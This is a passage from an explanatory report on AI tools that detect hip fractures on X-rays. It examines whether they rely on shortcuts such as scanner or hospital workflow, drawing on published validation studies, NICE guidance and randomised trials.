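To exclude people with Paget's disease, a radiographer could identify the deformity before the model gave a result, or the developers could train another small network to do so, like the one that already removes hips with metal. Liu and colleagues point out that exclusion can create a two-tier service, in which some patients never receive whatever benefit the model brings. People with Paget's disease would be no worse off than they are today, provided that doctors knew the model had not checked their X-rays and did not take the lack of a result to mean there was no fracture.

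Monitoring is hard because hospitals do not routinely record the correct diagnosis for every X-ray. Liu and colleagues suggest using reports of adverse events and feedback from staff, but make clear that these sources are incomplete. For hip fractures, surgical records would reveal most missed cases within days or weeks, as they did when the Adelaide team labeled its data. But a hospital that takes 1,600 emergency films a year might see only a couple of dozen abnormal hips in that time, even if they were as common as in the test images, so it would need about a year to collect enough of them.

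### Looking for the scanner without a record of it

An error review can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut causes errors. The missing drains were discovered because the test films included many untreated patients, whose condition the model often missed. If the Adelaide model gave higher scores to films from the emergency department's machines, the clearest sign would be missed fractures among patients X-rayed elsewhere in the hospital. All 400 test images came from the emergency department, so the test included none of these patients.

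Liu and colleagues would count a shortcut as an error even when the answer is right, because a flawed method makes later mistakes likely. By that definition, an auditor who reviews only wrong answers will miss some of the most important errors.

The Adelaide team could work around the missing scanner records by clustering its films, since clustering grouped the Mount Sinai films mainly by scanner. It could use the same network, trained on photographs, to look for groups that differ in grain or contrast, and assume that each group probably came from one scanner. It could then compare the model's scores for healthy hips across groups, and check whether the model missed a larger share of fractures in groups where fractures were rare. The Adelaide classifier's own features would suit this clustering less well, because training on fractures may have removed some traces of the scanner.

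Such groups would be guesses, and some might reflect the patient's build or the year of the X-ray. Healthy hips may also be harder to judge in one group than in another. But the X-rays span 11 years and a wide variety of equipment, and a radiographer who had worked at the hospital could probably tell which groups came from which room.

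## Tests of commercial hip fracture tools

Several studies published in 2026 tested commercial software that marks suspected fractures on X-rays. They report how accurate the software was at different hospitals, on different types of fracture and on bones in different condition. Readers have to infer whether a product relies on the scanner, the patient's age or the hospital's workflow by looking at which patients the studies included and which mistakes the software made.

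### Older patients in the emergency department

*Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* (Christensen, Elsoe and colleagues, 2026) tested Milvue's SmartUrgences software on the X-rays of 539 patients aged 60 or over from two emergency departments. The study was run from Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark. The software had been trained on 121,808 sets of X-rays from French radiology centers. Three radiologists and two surgeons decided who had a hip fracture, using later scans and hospital records but not the software's results.

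SmartUrgences reports a fracture when its confidence is above 0.90, "doubt" when it is between 0.10 and 0.90, and no fracture when it is below 0.10. The maker had set both thresholds beforehand. In the 487 patients who received a definite answer, the tool found 186 of 191 fractures, a sensitivity of 97.4%, and correctly cleared 256 of 296 people without one, a specificity of 86.5%. Its sensitivity stayed high in a new country, whereas the Adelaide model's sensitivity fell to 75% at Stanford.

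Christensen and colleagues took consecutive older patients who had come to an emergency department, which partly guarded against shortcuts. A program that recognised only old age and the emergency department's scanner would have reported a fracture in nearly all of them. *Cross-validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture classification and localization*, a Dutch test of another product, points out that many earlier evaluations used enriched samples that differed from daily practice.

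Scoring each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0 gives SmartUrgences an AUC of

(0.974 + 0.865) / 2 = 0.92

At Mount Sinai, the hospital process variables alone had an AUC of 0.89, but context should be much less useful in a group of only older emergency patients.

Artificial joints may have made the task easier, though. Of the 487 patients, 92 had a partial or total replacement of the hip being examined. This surgery removes the neck of the thigh bone, and the team excluded fractures around implants, so presumably none of the 92 had a hip fracture by the study's definition. If the software classified all 92 as unfractured, its specificity for the other patients without fractures was only 164 out of 204, or 80%. The article does not report specificity separately for hips with and without implants.

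The results also include a small comparison somewhat like a matched test, although the team did not present it as one. Doctors sent 31 patients for an MRI scan and 19 for a CT scan after the X-ray. These patients were probably more alike than the patients in the whole group, since doctors had wanted a closer look at all of them.

| Result of MRI or CT | Patients | Software reported a fracture | Doubt | No fracture |
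|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| No fracture | 39 | 6 | 8 | 25 |

SmartUrgences reported a fracture in 64% of the patients who had one and 15% of those who didn't. A program that responded only to age and urgency should have flagged similar shares of both groups. If no patient had both scans, the software also found 179 of the 182 fractures in patients who had neither. Those fractures were probably easier to see on the X-ray than the ones in scanned patients, but the patients' ages and the urgency of their orders may have been similar. Both comparisons suggest that the software responds to the fracture itself or to something the fracture changes, such as the position of the leg.

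This evidence is tentative because it depends on 11 fractures. The software was also in routine use at the time, so its results may have influenced who got a scan.

Christensen and colleagues report results by fracture type but not by scanner, department or order priority. They could have counted the 40 false alarms separately for each X-ray machine, though their study was rather small for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false alarm rates of 10% and 20% on two scanners, a study needs about

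(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 196

people without a fracture on each. The Danish study had 296 in total, with definite answers. Matching would have been difficult too, because there were fewer than two people without a fracture for every person with one, compared with about 28 non-fracture films for every fracture film at Mount Sinai.

### Old breaks and repaired hips

When another product made a mistake about an old fracture, it usually reported the fracture as new. *External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026), whose abstract does not name the product, covers 642 consecutive trauma patients from several hospitals for whom doctors had ordered X-rays of the hip or pelvis. Their median age was 82, and 262 of them had a fracture. The software's sensitivity was 87% (95% interval 83% to 91%) and its specificity was 86% (82% to 89%).

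The sensitivity is lower than that of SmartUrgences partly because the study also counted fractures of the pelvis and the acetabulum (the hip socket). The software did better on hip fractures alone.

| Fracture | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Femoral neck | 95% | 88–98% |
| Trochanteric (around the bony prominences below the neck) | 92% | 82–97% |
| Pelvic | 82% | 70–91% |
| Acetabular | 58% | 28–85% |

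The researchers were looking for hidden stratification, the problem that the Adelaide team had found in its own model. They sorted the fractures with the AO/OTA system, a standard classification that surgeons use, and found that most of the missed ones were subtle types. The hip fractures that the software missed most often were breaks just below the ball of the joint and simple trochanteric fractures. If the software ignored the bone, it would be expected to miss subtle and obvious fractures at similar rates, provided that the patients were otherwise similar. However, an obvious fracture tends to turn the leg further, so the software could be responding partly to the leg's position.

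In patients with an old fracture, specificity was 29% (confidence interval 13% to 51%). These figures are consistent with 7 correct results out of 24, which would mean the software wrongly reported a new fracture in 17 people. About 53 of the 380 people without a new fracture had a false alarm, so patients with an old fracture would make up 6% of the 380 but account for nearly a third of the false alarms. Without them, specificity would be about 90%.

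A healed fracture can leave the bone bent or uneven, so these errors suggest that the software responds to the shape of the bone but cannot reliably tell a new break from an old one. Age is an unlikely explanation, because most of the other patients were also old and only about one in ten of those without a fracture had a false alarm. Confusing old breaks with new ones is a serious weakness in a hip fracture tool, since many people who fall have broken a bone in an earlier fall. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* describes a comparison of three products on 1,037 adults, of whom 29.6% had a fracture somewhere but only 13.7% had an acute one.

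The Danish data point to a similar problem with SmartUrgences when we compare its "doubt" answers by type of implant. Surgeons use nails and sliding screws to repair broken hips. They also use partial joint replacements mostly for broken hips, but total replacements more often for arthritis.

| Hip under examination | Patients | "Doubt" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nail, sliding screw or partial replacement | 58 | 17 (29%) |
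| Total replacement | 71 | 1 (1%) |
| No implant | 410 | 34 (8%) |

The software was therefore most often unsure about hips that had probably been broken before. The type of implant could explain this, since the developers may have had fewer partial than total replacements in their training data. Metal alone cannot explain it, because total replacements also contain a lot of metal.

Only two of the 52 patients with a "doubt" answer had a hip fracture. Christensen and colleagues left all 52 out of their main analysis and describe the effect of including them as minor. Sensitivity does stay above 96% however these patients are counted, but counting "doubt" as an alarm raises the number of false alarms from 40 to 90 and lowers specificity to 74%. A hospital that orders a scan after every doubtful answer should expect the lower specificity.

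Old fractures would also complicate a matched test of these products. Controls chosen to resemble hip fracture patients would be older and more likely to have fallen before, so more of them would have an old break. If the share with an old break rose from 6% to 20%, then at the error rates above, false alarms would rise from 14% to 22%, even if the software used only the bone. Reporting results for patients with old fractures separately would help keep a weakness in reading bone from being mistaken for reliance on the hospital's workflow.

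### Junior doctors with and without the software

*Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool* (Bonde, Kjærgaard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a product helped eight junior doctors from an accident and emergency department. The doctors read 246 hip X-ray examinations with and without the software's answers, and two radiologists who specialise in bones and joints provided the correct diagnoses.

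| | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 0.89 (0.85–0.93) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
| Doctors with the software | 0.94 (0.92–0.97) | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) |
| Software alone | 0.99 (0.99–1.00) | 0.73 (0.67–0.80) |

With the software, the doctors missed about half as many fractures, and seven of the eight found more. Their specificity did not change significantly. The software wrongly flagged 27% of the examinations without a fracture, and the doctors using it wrongly flagged 9%, so they must have rejected at least two-thirds of its false alarms. They also rejected some correct alarms, since they missed 6% of the fractures and the software missed 1%.

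The doctors and the software combined did better than the results of either would suggest, so they made somewhat different mistakes. This does not show what the software was responding to, and the abstract gives no results by scanner, department or priority. The most useful next step would be finding out what the falsely flagged patients had in common.

A shortcut could make software look more helpful in a study like this. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), a committee notes that doctors in such studies typically read X-rays without seeing the patient, the history or the notes. If so, software that had picked up signs of age or a recent fall would give the doctors information they lacked. On the ward, they would already have that information and might count it twice. Retesting the doctors with the patient's history would show how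 much of the benefit remained.

The abstract describes the software as CE-marked, which means its maker can sell it in the European Union, but does not name it. *Protocol for the AutoRayValid-RBfracture Study*, by Ruitenbeek, Egnell and colleagues, lists one of Bonde's co-authors, Michael Lundemann, as working for the Danish company Radiobotics. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the software was the company's product, RBfracture.

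### One product at three hospitals

The AutoRayValid protocol led to a study of RBfracture, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. The software looks for fractures in the limbs as well as the hip. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) reports that the team tested it on 500 consecutive patients aged 21 or over from each of three academic hospitals, in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Sensitivity was between 80% and 86% and specificity between 93% and 96%, with no significant difference between the hospitals. The article gives no separate figures for hips.

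Twelve clinicians, four from each hospital, also read X-rays from their own hospital with and without the software. Using the software raised their sensitivity by 11 percentage points and left their specificity practically unchanged.

Similar results at three hospitals are evidence that RBfracture does not depend on one hospital's scanners. If it had learned to associate a certain detector's grain with fractures, that association would not help where the emergency department had a different detector, and it would cause errors where the outpatient clinic had the same one. The pneumonia models of Zech and colleagues lost accuracy in this way when they could no longer use the hospital as a clue.

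But many signals are the same everywhere. A program could report a hip fracture whenever the leg is turned outward. If the leg is turned outward in 85% of patients with a fracture and 5% of the others at all three hospitals, the program will have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% at each one without detecting a crack. Other programs could rely on old age, thin bones or an awkward view taken in a hurry. Even a scanner signal could work in different countries if their emergency departments buy similar machines. To expose such a program, researchers would need controls with the same signal, such as people whose legs are turned outward for another reason.

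The study's protocol did remove one kind of clue, signs of earlier treatment, by excluding follow-up films and patients with a cast or metal near the suspected fracture. A cast usually means doctors have already found a break, so including patients with casts could have made the software look more accurate than it was, as chest drains did for the model for collapsed lungs. The exclusions also mean the results provide little evidence about how the software performs on repaired hips.

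The lack of a significant difference between hospitals does not rule out a real one. If 150 of a hospital's 500 patients had a fracture, a sensitivity of 83% would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so a real gap of several points could easily go undetected. Only some of the 150 would have hip fractures, so even larger differences between hospitals could be missed for hips.

For wrists, hands and fingers, the team did find a difference between hospitals, which the similar overall figures had hidden. Sensitivity was 75% at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the other two (p = 0.004). The cause could be the equipment, the mix of fractures or the way each hospital positions the hand. Results by scanner might help to show which, but AuntMinnie's account does not include them. The researchers plan to measure performance before and after local calibration. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led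 study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection*, which describes an earlier presentation of work at the three hospitals, also says the software may need adjusting for different parts of the body.

Three of the protocol's 12 authors worked for Radiobotics. Company researchers often join such studies because they know the software best, but an independent team with access to the scanner records would provide stronger evidence.

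### What NICE asks for

NICE assessed five fracture detection products for urgent care in January 2025. It allowed the health service in England to use four of them (BoneView, Rayvolve, RBfracture and Milvue's TechCare Alert) while the companies collect more evidence, which they must submit within two years. It restricted the fifth, qMSK, to research. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* says the committee cannot recommend a product unless its company fills the essential gaps in the evidence.

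The committee had evidence from 16 studies, none from urgent care in the United Kingdom. Most were retrospective and used a case-control design, in which researchers select people with and without fractures separately. Some included the software's output in the reference diagnosis, which makes the software look more accurate than it is.

In *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence support*, a study of RBfracture, 15 readers examined 340 cases from a dataset described as balanced. The software raised their sensitivity from 72% to 80%, and from 60% to 71% for fractures that were not obvious. In this kind of study, "balanced" usually means similar numbers of people with and without a fracture. The two groups can still differ in age, scanner or urgency, and a model can use any of these differences as a shortcut to predict fractures.

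NICE wants to know how accurately staff detect fractures with and without the software, how often the software fails to process an image, and whether using it changes treatment or referrals. It also asks for results by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and conditions that affect the bones. These conditions include Paget's disease, which was common among the cases the Adelaide model got wrong. The breakdowns could show whether a product works badly for some groups of patients.

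The evidence list in NICE's guidance does not include accuracy by scanner, department or order priority, or matched controls. A company could therefore supply everything on the list without testing whether its product relies on the hospital's workflow. Reporting accuracy by scanner would take little extra work, because the file header normally records which scanner was used.

NICE considers the clinical risk low because a doctor makes the treatment decision and a radiologist or reporting radiographer usually checks the X-ray afterwards. It also suggests that staff read each X-ray before looking at the software's answer, so that they don't rely on the software too much.

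The committee also discussed false alarms, which an economic model of hip fractures had assumed would always lead to unnecessary surgery. Clinical experts called this highly unlikely, since doctors who were unsure would normally order a CT or MRI scan first. For a product with a specificity of 73%, false alarms would then mainly lead to a large number of scans and a wait for the patients who need them.

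NICE advises on whether the health service should use a product, which is separate from permission to sell it. Christensen and colleagues report that TechCare Alert has a CE mark as a class IIa medical device and that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared a version called TechCare Trauma. A device's class reflects how much risk it carries in its intended use, so a hospital cannot use it to predict how the software will perform on a particular scanner.

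### Randomised trials

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues announced a randomised trial of the Adelaide model in a clinical setting at the end of their 2022 article. Two web searches found no registration or results, though a trial registry might still list the trial. The team also offered to share the model on request, so a hospital that keeps scanner records could run the check that was impossible with the Adelaide data.

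A trial of RBfracture is further along. *UK's first randomised controlled trial of AI-assisted fracture detection in ED launched* (Oxford University Hospitals, 2025) announced it in October 2025, and *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues) describes its design. The trial covers emergency departments and minor injuries units in four health service trusts in the Thames Valley. Each site alternates monthly between having the software on and off for six months, and the starting condition is chosen at random. Radiobotics funds the trial. The trial's registry entry, *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department* (ISRCTN, 2026), was last updated in February 2026, when the trial was still recruiting and had no results.

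The main outcome is the share of patients who have unnecessary contact with the health service, such as a scan or repeat visit, because of a wrong diagnosis. This will show whether the software helps patients in practice, which no test on stored X-rays can do. The result will include any harm from double counting.

However, the trial will not show what the software responds to. Each site uses the same scanners whether the software is on or off, so a shortcut that works at that site will help in every month the software is on. The benefit might not last if the hospital replaced its scanners.

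The researchers plan to report sensitivity and specificity by body region, type of fracture, age, ethnicity and other illnesses. Their registered plan does not mention scanners, but in it they promise to give other researchers access to anonymised data from about 45,000 fracture cases. If the data still include the scanner's make and model, researchers could compare false alarm rates between scanners, and between emergency departments and minor injuries units, with far more patients than any of the hip studies had.
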